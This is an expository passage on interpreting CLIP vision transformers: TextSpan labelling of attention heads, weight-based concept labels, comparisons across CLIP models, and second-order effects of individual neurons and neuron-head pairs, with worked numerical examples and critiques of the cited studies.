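To avoid reading the labels of all 384 heads, Gandelsman and colleagues first checked which contributions affect the output directly. They used three OpenCLIP models trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. They mean-ablated the direct effects of all MLP blocks at once, using averages over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a separate test, they did the same with the part of each attention block's output that comes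 from the class token attending to itself. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Without MLPs | Without class token | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

For ViT-L/14, removing the direct effects of every MLP lowers accuracy by 1.13 points. Removing the direct effects of all attention layers except the last four also changes accuracy little, but removing those of the last four as well reduces it drastically. This leaves 64 heads to label, 16 in each of the last four layers.

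These figures cover direct effects only. The late heads contribute nearly all of the direct effect on the output, but their inputs still come from the MLPs and the first 20 layers.

### How TextSpan chooses its texts

A head's contribution differs from image to image, and the aim is to describe the differences in words. Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the head's contributions on $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. A set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ spans a subspace of the shared space, namely everything that one can build by adding and scaling the text vectors. The variance that the set explains is the variance that remains after projection onto this subspace:

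$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\rVert^2$$

Principal component analysis solves the same problem when any direction is allowed. No such formula exists when the directions must come from a list of texts, so Gandelsman and colleagues use a greedy method, which takes the best text available at each step. They call it TextSpan:

1. Run the images through CLIP and store the head's contributions as the rows of a matrix $C$.
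2. Encode every text in the pool, and project each text vector onto the span of the head's contributions. This discards the parts of a text's meaning that the head never writes.
3. Take the dot product of every text with every contribution, and compute for each text the variance of its dot products across the images. Select the text with the highest variance.
4. Subtract from every contribution, and from every text, the part that lies along the selected text.
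5. Go back to step 3 until there are $m$ texts.

In an invented example, a head's output has only two dimensions. Its contributions on four images, after subtracting the average, are $(3,1)$, $(-3,1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,-1)$. The pool has three texts: "red" at $(1,0)$, "round" at $(0,1)$ and "red and round" at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The dot products with "red" are 3, −3, 3 and −3, which have a variance of 9. For "round" they are 1, 1, −1 and −1, with a variance of 1. For "red and round" they are 3, −1.8, 1.8 and −3, with a variance of $(9 + 3.24 + 3.24 + 9)/4 = 6.12$. TextSpan selects "red" because it has the highest variance. The total variance is 10, so "red" explains 90% of the variance in the head's contributions on these images.

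Step 4 then sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. The contributions become $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$, "round" stays at $(0,1)$, and the mixed text shrinks to $(0, 0.6)$. The variances are now 1 for "round" and 0.36 for the mixed text, so TextSpan selects "round", and the two selected words together explain all the variance. If the algorithm restored the mixed text's length after the subtraction, both texts would be $(0,1)$ and have the same variance. Not rescaling favours texts that add something new over texts that mostly repeat an earlier choice.

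The result depends on the images as well as the head. Suppose most of the red things in the dataset are tomatoes, and the contributions are $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The total variance is still 10, but "red" and "round" now each have a variance of 5 and the mixed text has 8.84, so TextSpan selects "red and round" first. On a dataset with more varied shapes, the same head could get the label "red". Variance also ignores sign, so TextSpan can select a text because some images score far below average on it. The head may therefore push image representations away from the text as often as toward it.

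### Heads for colour, number, shape, texture and place

Gandelsman and colleagues published the first five texts that TextSpan selected for each of the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14. The table gives some of the clearest cases. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | Property | Texts among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
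| Layer 23, head 10 | Number | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 22, head 0 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
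| Layer 22, head 2 | Kind of place | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

(The main text places the texture head at layer 23, head 12, but the full list has the same five texts at layer 22, head 0.)

These heads are property-specific, though their names are simplifications. The number head's texts include both written numbers and groups of people, so it may respond to the digit 3 on a sign as well as to three dogs. Besides the colour head, three others (heads 0 and 9 of layer 21 and head 10 of layer 22) also have five colour texts each. Switching off one of the four would leave three that also contribute colour information, as with the redundant colour head in the toy-car example.

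To check the labels, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images whose head contribution was most similar to the head's first text. The images matched the descriptions, and in most cases they also matched for heads picked at random. Splitting the output by patch gives another check. In a photograph of Paris, the text that best fits the output of head 13 in layer 22 is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contribute to it show the Eiffel Tower. Both checks rely on examples and on the same text encoder that supplied the labels. The rotation test that Bau and colleagues ran on neurons would be useful here. If random mixtures of the 16 heads in a layer received equally coherent texts, the coherence would come from the method rather than the heads.

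Gandelsman and colleagues also tested how much the texts capture. They replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto that head's 60 texts, mean-ablated all the MLPs and earlier attention layers, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy fell from 75.25% for the full model to 72.77%. Ablating the MLPs alone lowers it to 74.12%, so projecting onto the texts accounts for at most 1.35 points of the drop.

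This is weaker evidence for the labels than it looks, because each head's output in ViT-L/14 is computed from only 64 numbers. Apart from constant offsets, the output can therefore vary along only 64 independent directions in the 768-dimensional space. TextSpan first projects the texts into this smaller space, and any 60 independent directions would span nearly all of it, whatever the texts meant. The comparison at smaller sizes is more informative. Gandelsman and colleagues tried sets of 10 to 60 texts and compared their sentences with common English words and with random vectors. The sentences preserved more accuracy at every size, which suggests that they lie closer to the directions the heads use most.

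### Heads without a clear role

Many heads get lists of texts that don't share a single property. The texts for head 3 of layer 21, for example, mention a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra, a sports challenge and the Namib Desert. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent property, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads may have a coherent role only when combined with others.

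The labels depend on the pool of candidate sentences. The researchers made theirs by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for general descriptions of images. After looking at the first results, they asked for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as colours and letters, and ended with 3,498. This gave finer labels to the heads they had already recognised. It did not help label heads whose property was missing from the first list, so the share of heads with clear roles partly reflects what the researchers noticed early on. They also tried a pool of 28,767 sentences written for the individual ImageNet classes. This pool gave higher accuracy than the general one with few texts per head and about the same accuracy with 60, as expected if 60 directions nearly span a head's output space.

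*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) criticises TextSpan for relying on generic texts and on a person to interpret them. It also raises an ambiguity that no choice of text pool would remove. When backgrounds correlate with classes in the data, a head labelled "location" might encode the background itself or its association with a class of bird. When the paper changed the task from naming the bird to naming the background, a different head contributed most.

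### Reading labels from the weights

TextSpan needs images, and they influence the labels. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid running images through the heads by analysing the matrix $W_{VO}$, which determines what a head copies. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

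Each part reads one direction $u_j$ from the residual stream and writes another direction $v_j$ to it, with strength $\sigma_j$. Gentile and colleagues project each $v_j$ into the shared image-text space and describe it with a few concepts from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million entries. They pick the concepts one at a time, as TextSpan does, but they score each concept on both how well it matches what the earlier ones left unexplained and how closely it resembles them. A parameter $\lambda$ balances these two criteria. At $\lambda = 0$, the lists reconstruct the direction well but are jumbled, while taking the closest concepts gives readable lists that miss part of the direction.

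The labels are finer than TextSpan's. The strongest direction that head 8 of layer 23 writes is labelled "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", while other directions of the same head stand for other colours. The two methods largely agree on the same model. Each finds a head for pairs and small groups (layer 20, head 4), one for seasons (layer 22, head 7) and one for kinds of place (layer 22, head 2). TextSpan depends on how the head behaves on ImageNet and the newer method on fixed weights, so their agreement is the best evidence that the labels reflect the heads and not the dataset. The methods aren't fully independent, since both rely on CLIP's text encoder. The newer method also uses some image data, because it corrects for the different average positions of image and text vectors with a mean over a large image collection.

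A head can have a clear role even when its TextSpan descriptions are unclear. For head 11 of layer 23, TextSpan gives two letters of the alphabet, followed by "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". Gentile and colleagues analyse the head's weights and find that its strongest directions stand for different letters, including C, M and S. TextSpan missed this property because of the texts or images it used, which is the second of Gandelsman's explanations. But some directions are hard to describe even with 50 concepts each. Gentile and colleagues suggest that these carry information with no human-readable meaning, which would support the explanation that some heads have no coherent property.

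A head's weights show what it could write if its input pointed in a certain direction and it attended to the right place, but not how often this happens. Some weights are also hard to interpret. One part of the colour head in layer 23 reads orange and writes purple, and another reads yellow and writes blue. This might be a real computation, or it might come from interpreting the reading direction in a space that fits it badly, since Gentile and colleagues got less faithful reconstructions for the directions heads read than for those they write.

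Other work also analyzes individual heads with larger dictionaries. *Head Pursuit* (2025) applies a related search to language models, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a separate sparse encoder on each head's output to keep the features of different heads apart.

### Encoders that never learned from text

Most image encoders have no matching text encoder, so their heads' outputs can't be compared directly with text. Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the method to five such encoders: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained to classify ImageNet images, and DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on images without labels. Swin and MaxViT also restrict attention to windows or grids and merge patches between layers, so splitting the output would require a new derivation for each design. The researchers instead wrote a program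 that works backwards from the final representation through the model's recorded operations, splitting every sum and stopping at each non-linear operation. This produces direct contributions $c_i$ that add up to the final representation.

Each contribution then needs a translation into CLIP's space. Balasubramanian and colleagues train a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component by minimising

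$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \rVert_F$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's representation of the same image. The left-hand term makes the translated contributions add up to something that points the same way as CLIP's vector. The other term keeps each map close to a rotation. A rotation preserves lengths, so a component that varies more with shape than with texture will still do so after translation. An unrestricted map could stretch the texture direction and change the component's label.

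They tested the translation on DeiT, whose final layer has a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Running TextSpan with these vectors gives every component a list of ten classes without any translation, and a good translation should produce the same list from CLIP's text vectors. The full method recovered 18.5% of the classes exactly, compared with 15.5% for separate maps without the rotation term, 8% for one map shared by all components, and about 1% expected by chance. Some of the incorrect classes were close in meaning to the correct ones, such as bookcase for library. The translation therefore preserves some information, but any single label for a head in one of these models is much less certain than in CLIP.

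Partly for this reason, Balasubramanian and colleagues score every pair of component and property instead of assigning one role to each component. To score a component for "pattern", they take a few texts such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", project the component's contribution and the whole representation onto the subspace these texts span, and measure how closely the two projections correlate across images. They compared the resulting rankings of components with rankings based on how well each component retrieves the images that CLIP would retrieve for the same texts. The average rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the model. Both rankings depend on CLIP, so the comparison is mainly a check that the score works as intended.

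The scores show that many components encode the same property, and that in Swin and MaxViT no single component responds strongly to any property, but groups of them do. This directly supports Gandelsman's third explanation, that some heads have a role only in combination. An ablation by Balasubramanian and colleagues also supports this explanation. When they mean-ablated layers one after another from the end, the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 fell to zero after a few layers, while the models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half of their layers were gone. CLIP's late heads may be unusually easy to label because its direct contributions are concentrated in so few of them.

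### Comparing six CLIP models

CLIP models also differ from one another. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models: three sizes, each in an OpenAI and an OpenCLIP version. They then gave ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and had it propose a property for each head based on the head's texts. The entanglement score measures how often heads share a property, so lower is better if one wants a separate head for each property. The association score is the share of heads for which the researchers judged that at least three texts fit the property.

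Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, returned to the same six models with a stricter procedure. They took five texts per head and counted how many fit the property according to all three of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. For comparison with the association score, the table adds up their published shares to give the share of heads with at least three fitting texts.

| Model | Entanglement (2024) | At least 3 fit (2024) | At least 3 fit (2025) | All 5 fit (2025) |
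|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.520 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 0.541 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

Both studies conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. The two large models have the lowest entanglement scores, which supports this conclusion. (The 2024 text describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its small ones, but the figures show the reverse.) The share of heads with five fitting texts also rises with model size among both the OpenAI and the OpenCLIP models. But when only three fitting texts are required, OpenAI's large model has a lower share than both of its smaller ones in the 2025 figures.

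A bigger problem is that the two middle columns should measure nearly the same thing, but for the DataComp model they give 14.5% and 62.6%. The later figure required three judges to agree, which should have made it lower, yet it is more than four times as high. In a 2025 reliability check, one of the researchers rated 100 texts by hand and agreed closely with the language models, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 to 0.83, but this does not explain the discrepancy.

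Broad labels may explain part of the gap. Of the ten heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with a perfect score, two are labelled "Visual", one "Subjects" and one "Creative". Almost any description of a picture fits "Visual", so a head with that label can score five out of five without specialising in anything. Like recall for neuron labels, the score doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. Sensible labels also overlap heavily, with nine of the 16 perfect-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled "Locations".

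The 2025 study also tested whether the labels predict what happens when heads are switched off, by setting their attention weights to zero and letting the change affect later layers. The clearest result was on Country-211, a test in which the model must name the country where a photograph was taken. Switching off the location heads of ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while switching off heads for unrelated properties had little effect, as one would expect if the labels were correct. The contrast was much smaller for objects in ViT-B/32, where switching off object heads lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and switching off location heads lowered it by 0.6.

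Madasu and colleagues also claim that heads with perfect scores matter more to the model in general. Switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other heads at random, averaged over five draws, though the gap was smaller in the larger models. They also compared perfect heads with heads that have at most one fitting text, but those are rare, so the two groups differ in size. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, there are 21 perfect heads and only three of the others. The result is also sometimes reversed, so heads whose texts make no sense together can evidently still be important. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, switching off 13 perfect heads reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 82.82% to 78.91%, while switching off the six heads with the least consistent texts reduced it to 75.38%.

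### Newer encoders

All six of these models follow the original CLIP design closely. Gentile and colleagues found matching heads in models of other sizes and in MobileCLIP, a family of models built for efficiency and trained differently. The colour head of ViT-L/14 has counterparts in the last layers of ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and a location head appears in ViT-H/14 and MobileCLIP. The researchers conclude that such specialisation is a fundamental property of these models. That seems too strong a claim for a handful of heads matched by reading their labels, but the recurrence of the same few properties is hard to attribute to chance.

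The evidence is thinner for encoders that many generative models use today. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares an encoder with full attention in every layer to one in the style of Qwen2.5-VL, where 28 of the 32 layers restrict attention to small windows. It describes heads that specialise in objects or in the background across many kinds of scene. It assigns these roles based on where the heads attend, not on what they copy from there.

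It is an open question whether SigLIP has property-specific heads like CLIP's. SigLIP is Google's contrastive model, which learns to judge each image-text pair separately instead of picking the right text out of a batch. It has a text encoder, so researchers can also use sentences to label directions in its output space. But it has no class token and instead pools the patches with a further attention block at the end. Researchers would have to trace each head's contribution through that block before they could label it.

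## Tracing what a CLIP neuron adds to the output through later attention layers

TextSpan labels a head by its direct effect on the output, but a single neuron's direct effect is negligible. Gandelsman and colleagues found that removing the direct effects of all the MLPs at once barely lowered ImageNet accuracy. Removing a neuron and rerunning the later layers also reveals little, because other neurons carry the same information and later layers can make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured a neuron's second-order effect, which is what it adds to the output through the later attention heads.

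### Why removing a neuron shows so little

If ten neurons respond to snow, removing one leaves nine that still do, which is ordinary redundancy. In self-repair, later components also change their output in ways that offset the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word. For most prompts and layers, the loss from removing a layer was smaller than that layer's direct effect. One would expect the loss to be larger, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of input.

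Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the logit is the model's raw score for the correct next word and DE is the head's direct effect on that score. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the summed vector, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left. CLIP's classifications don't depend on the length of the image vector, so any self-repair in CLIP must come from elsewhere in the network.

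Some later components may have opposed the removed one all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. Instead of deleting the neurons that carry the verdict, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal. At +1 the signal is unaltered, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it favours the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on after a failure would contribute nothing new at first and then rise. Most of the later units followed a straight line instead:

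$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the unit's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is the slope. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of 81 units and was negative for 52 of those. Units with a negative slope counteract the signal in the intact model, and counteract it less when the signal weakens.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead describe self-repair as a dormant backup that becomes active. They search for components whose removal matters more once the main component is gone. But a unit with a negative slope can also pass that test, so the graded experiment is better evidence about the mechanism. In the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested only units whose output favours or suppresses words for "true" and "false". They also tested GPT-2 Small on identifying the indirect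 object of a sentence. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, all seven with negative slopes. Neither experiment involved a vision model.

### Following a neuron's output through the later heads

Let $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on token $i$ of image $I$, and $w^{l,n}$ the neuron's fixed output vector. The neuron adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\, w^{l,n}$ to token $i$.

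A head in a later layer $l'$ then reads the token. It multiplies the token by its matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ and by the attention weight $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$, and writes the result to the class token, which $P$ projects into the shared image-text space. With the attention weights fixed, all these steps are linear (apart from layer normalisation), so one can follow the neuron's share of the token separately from the rest. Summing over tokens, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect:

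$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l,\;h} \Big(\underbrace{\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)}_{\text{depends on the image}}\Big)\;\underbrace{P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

The activation measures how strongly the neuron fires on a patch, and the attention weight measures how much of that patch a given head passes on. The fixed part is a vector in the shared space, and each pair of a neuron and a later head has its own.

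Suppose a neuron fires only on the patch that shows a wheel, with an activation of 4, and only two later heads follow it. The fixed vectors are $(2,1)$ for head A and $(1,3)$ for head B. If head A gives the wheel patch a weight of 0.5 and head B gives it 0.1, the second-order effect is

$$4 \times 0.5 \times (2,1) + 4 \times 0.1 \times (1,3) = (4.4,\ 3.2)$$

If the activation halves, the effect becomes $(2.2, 1.6)$, which has the same direction. If the two attention weights are swapped, it becomes $(2.8, 6.4)$, which has a different direction. A neuron's second-order effect can therefore change direction from image to image, even though its output vector is fixed.

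Gandelsman and colleagues handle layer normalisation in the same way as for heads. Most of what this adds is constant, so mean-ablation ignores it.

### One direction per neuron, and few images

The main experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons each. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of every neuron in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0), which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. In ViT-L/14 the largest drop was smaller, and the losses were spread over more layers.

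The formula counts only paths that go from a neuron through one attention head and straight to the output. An early neuron may act mainly through longer paths, so the position of the peak doesn't mean that earlier neurons matter less.

Mean-ablating each neuron's effect on all images except those where it was largest hardly changed accuracy. Ablating the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest reduced accuracy substantially. The paper concludes that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

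They also tested how far the effect varies in direction. A neuron in layer 9 has 24 later heads, each with its own fixed vector, so its effect could spread over as many as 24 directions. For each neuron they took the images with the largest effects and computed the first principal component $r_n^l$, the direction along which the effects vary most. They then replaced every effect in the layer with

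$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\, r_n^l + b_n^l$$

where $x_n^l(I)$ is a single number per image and $b_n^l$ is the average effect. Accuracy barely fell. One direction is therefore enough to describe what a neuron contributes to classification by this route, which makes it possible to label the neuron with text.

### Second-order and indirect effects compared

For layer 9, Gandelsman and colleagues made the same two measurements of indirect effects. They replaced every neuron's activation with its average for each token, then recomputed the later layers.

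| Effect measured in layer 9 | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The second-order effect is easier to label than the indirect effect because a single direction explains more of its variance, as the variance column shows. Later layers respond to the loss of a neuron differently on different images, so no single direction captures much of the indirect effect. Even for the second-order effect, one direction explains less than half of the variance. Since accuracy barely fell, the rest must either matter little for telling ImageNet classes apart or largely cancel out across neurons.

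Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair, which hides what the neurons do from measurements of indirect effects. Later units that counteract the neurons even when nothing has been removed would produce the same difference. Suppose a neuron adds 0.10 to the margin for the right class through later heads, while a later unit that takes the neuron's output as input subtracts 0.06. Removing the neuron removes both effects, so the margin falls by 0.04. Removing only the second-order effect lowers the margin by 0.10, because the 0.06 subtraction remains. We can't tell from the table whether CLIP's later layers compensate for the removal or were already counteracting layer 9.

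Without the contribution of layer 9's neurons to individual images, the model still classifies 52.3% correctly, which shows how much it needs these neurons. The lower second-order accuracy isn't a better measure of that need, because it reflects how much class information the neurons send through the heads.

Ablating a whole layer at once makes sense because adding up the losses from removing components one by one can badly understate the loss from removing them together. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention with another kind of layer. Removing all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone.

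As a control, they also made a change of the same size as removing an attention block, at the same place, but shuffled its channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, removing the block reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two reduced performance by almost the same amount on average. The layer 9 comparison in CLIP has no such control, so part of the fall to 29.6% could come from the size of the change and not from the information it removed.

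### Turning a direction into words

TextSpan looks for texts that explain how a head's many outputs vary. For a neuron there is only one direction to describe, so Gandelsman and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma_j^{l,n}\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j), \qquad \text{with only } m \text{ of the } \gamma_j^{l,n} \text{ non-zero}$$

This sparse coding uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the text closest to the direction, subtracts what that text explains, and then picks the text closest to the remainder. After each choice, it recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far.

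In an invented example, the neuron's direction is $(1.4, 0.8, 0.1)$ and the pool contains "yacht" at $(1,0,0)$, "cabriolet" at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and "snowy" at $(0,0,1)$. The dot products are 1.4, 1.48 and 0.1, so the method picks "cabriolet" with a weight of 1.48. Subtracting it leaves $(0.512, -0.384, 0.1)$, which is closest to "yacht", so the method picks that next. Recalculating the weights gives 1.0 for "cabriolet" and 0.8 for "yacht", which leaves $(0,0,0.1)$.

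The researchers tried lists of 4 to 128 texts per neuron, drawn from two pools: common English words and about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Directions reconstructed from 128 texts gave nearly the original accuracy. Full descriptions did better than single words in short lists, but the difference disappeared in long ones. The table shows some of the leading texts for four neurons in layer 9.

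| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | "Picture with falling snowflakes" |
| 391 | woodworking, cedar, heirloom | "Image with a wooden cutting board" |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | "Photo with a lime garnish" |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | "Photo that features a stretch limousine" |

Neuron 391 comes closest of these to matching a visual property, because most of its texts are about wood. Some attention heads have lists of texts that are mainly about colour, shape or number, but none of the eight neurons in the published examples does.

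Texts can also have negative weights, but a negative weight doesn't necessarily show that the neuron pushes images away from a concept. A principal component has no natural sign, because $r$ and $-r$ describe the same line. For neuron 974, "runners" and "races" have positive weights in the list of words, while "Photograph taken during a race" has a negative weight in the list of descriptions. The two lists may have used opposite signs.

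### Evidence that CLIP's neurons mix concepts

Neuron 2914 is the main example of a polysemantic neuron. Its words refer to both a yacht and a cabriolet (a convertible car), and the images on which it has the largest effect show both boats and cars. The images are better evidence than the words, because matching pursuit with 128 words from a pool of 30,000 would produce a mixture even for a random direction. Gandelsman and colleagues selected the images only by the size of the neuron's effect, without using a text pool.

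But one could also read this neuron's role as "luxury". That would cover the yacht, the cabriolet and the limousine, along with two more of its leading descriptions, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. It wouldn't cover "motorhome" or a description of a Bullmastiff's neck folds. Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which concepts the observer recognises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines concepts broadly enough to include ones with no natural human description, and calls neurons polysemantic when their concepts seem unrelated to a human observer. It attributes the mixing partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons.

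Gandelsman and colleagues used words that share neurons to generate misleading images. CLIP misclassified these images more often than images based on random neurons, which suggests that at least some of the overlaps affect its output and aren't just products of the word lists.

*CoE* (2025) measures polysemanticity numerically and finds more of it in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP than in a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet. In both models, it is greatest in the intermediate stages. The comparison may be unfair to CLIP because each concept is represented by 15 image patches from ImageNet, which differs from CLIP's training images. A neuron for comic-book characters could look incoherent if the test images contain none.

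### Pairing a neuron with one head

If a neuron's effect mixes several concepts, perhaps different heads pass on different ones. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman examine each combination of neuron and head separately. The ResNet versions of CLIP suit this approach because their last convolutional layer feeds a single attention layer, the attention pooling, which produces the image representation. Here the class token starts as the average of the image tokens. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

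$$r^{n,h}(I) = \sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^h(I)\, z_{i,n}(I)\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the value of neuron $n$ at token $i$, $a_i^h$ is the attention weight, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. Adding up all the pairs gives the whole representation. The main model, RN50x16, has 3,072 such neurons and 48 heads, or 147,456 pairs.

Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron-head pair's contribution with its projection onto one direction plus an average, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron brought it back only to 70.0%. The result for pairs follows from the definition. Everything before $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ in the formula is a number and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is fixed, so a pair can write in only one direction. The drop for whole neurons shows that the heads send a neuron's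 signal in directions different enough to affect classification.

The contributions are also concentrated in a few neuron-head pairs. Keeping the top 20% of pairs and mean-ablating the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Some of this gap is expected, because keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs, while selecting individual pairs can leave out the unimportant heads. The size of the gap still suggests that most neurons act mainly through a few heads.

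Some neuron-head pairs seem to represent a narrower version of their neuron's concept. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its leading words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Through head 21, it contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. But none of the words for this pair are about clothing, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The narrower label therefore comes from the top images and has the same weaknesses as any label based on them. Bu and Gandelsman found similar pairs for all six neurons they examined. These six came from a group of 30 neurons whose directions closely matched an English word, so the result may not hold for neurons that are harder to name.

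They also tried to measure the mixing. For each neuron and each pair, they took the ten images with the largest contributions and computed the inertia of the image vectors, which is the sum of their squared distances from their average. Low inertia means that the ten images are alike. Many more pairs than neurons had low inertia, but there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the higher count doesn't establish that a larger share of pairs had low inertia.

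The images came from a set of only 1,000, about one for each ImageNet class if the classes were evenly represented. Such a set is unlikely to contain ten pictures of butterfly clothing, so even a pair that responded only to butterfly clothing would have other images in its top ten. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids using a fixed number of top images by averaging the similarity of all pairs of images in a large set, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the component.

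A test on photographs of cars gives better support for the labels. Bu and Gandelsman chose the five pairs closest to the word "yellow" and compared their share of the output with the presence of yellow cars. The correlation averaged 0.85, and for "convertible" it was 0.71. Small groups of pairs can therefore track a colour, but the test doesn't show that they do so better than whole neurons. Bu and Gandelsman also acknowledge that many pairs are still polysemantic.

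### Effects on attention and on other neurons

Both methods treat the attention weights as fixed, but neurons help determine them, because a head computes its queries and keys from tokens that already contain the neurons' output. Like the invented head that marks where the toy car is, a neuron could therefore affect which patches a later head collects colour information from without writing any colour information itself. The formula for $\phi$ would not count that information as part of the neuron's contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues leave these effects on queries and keys to future work.

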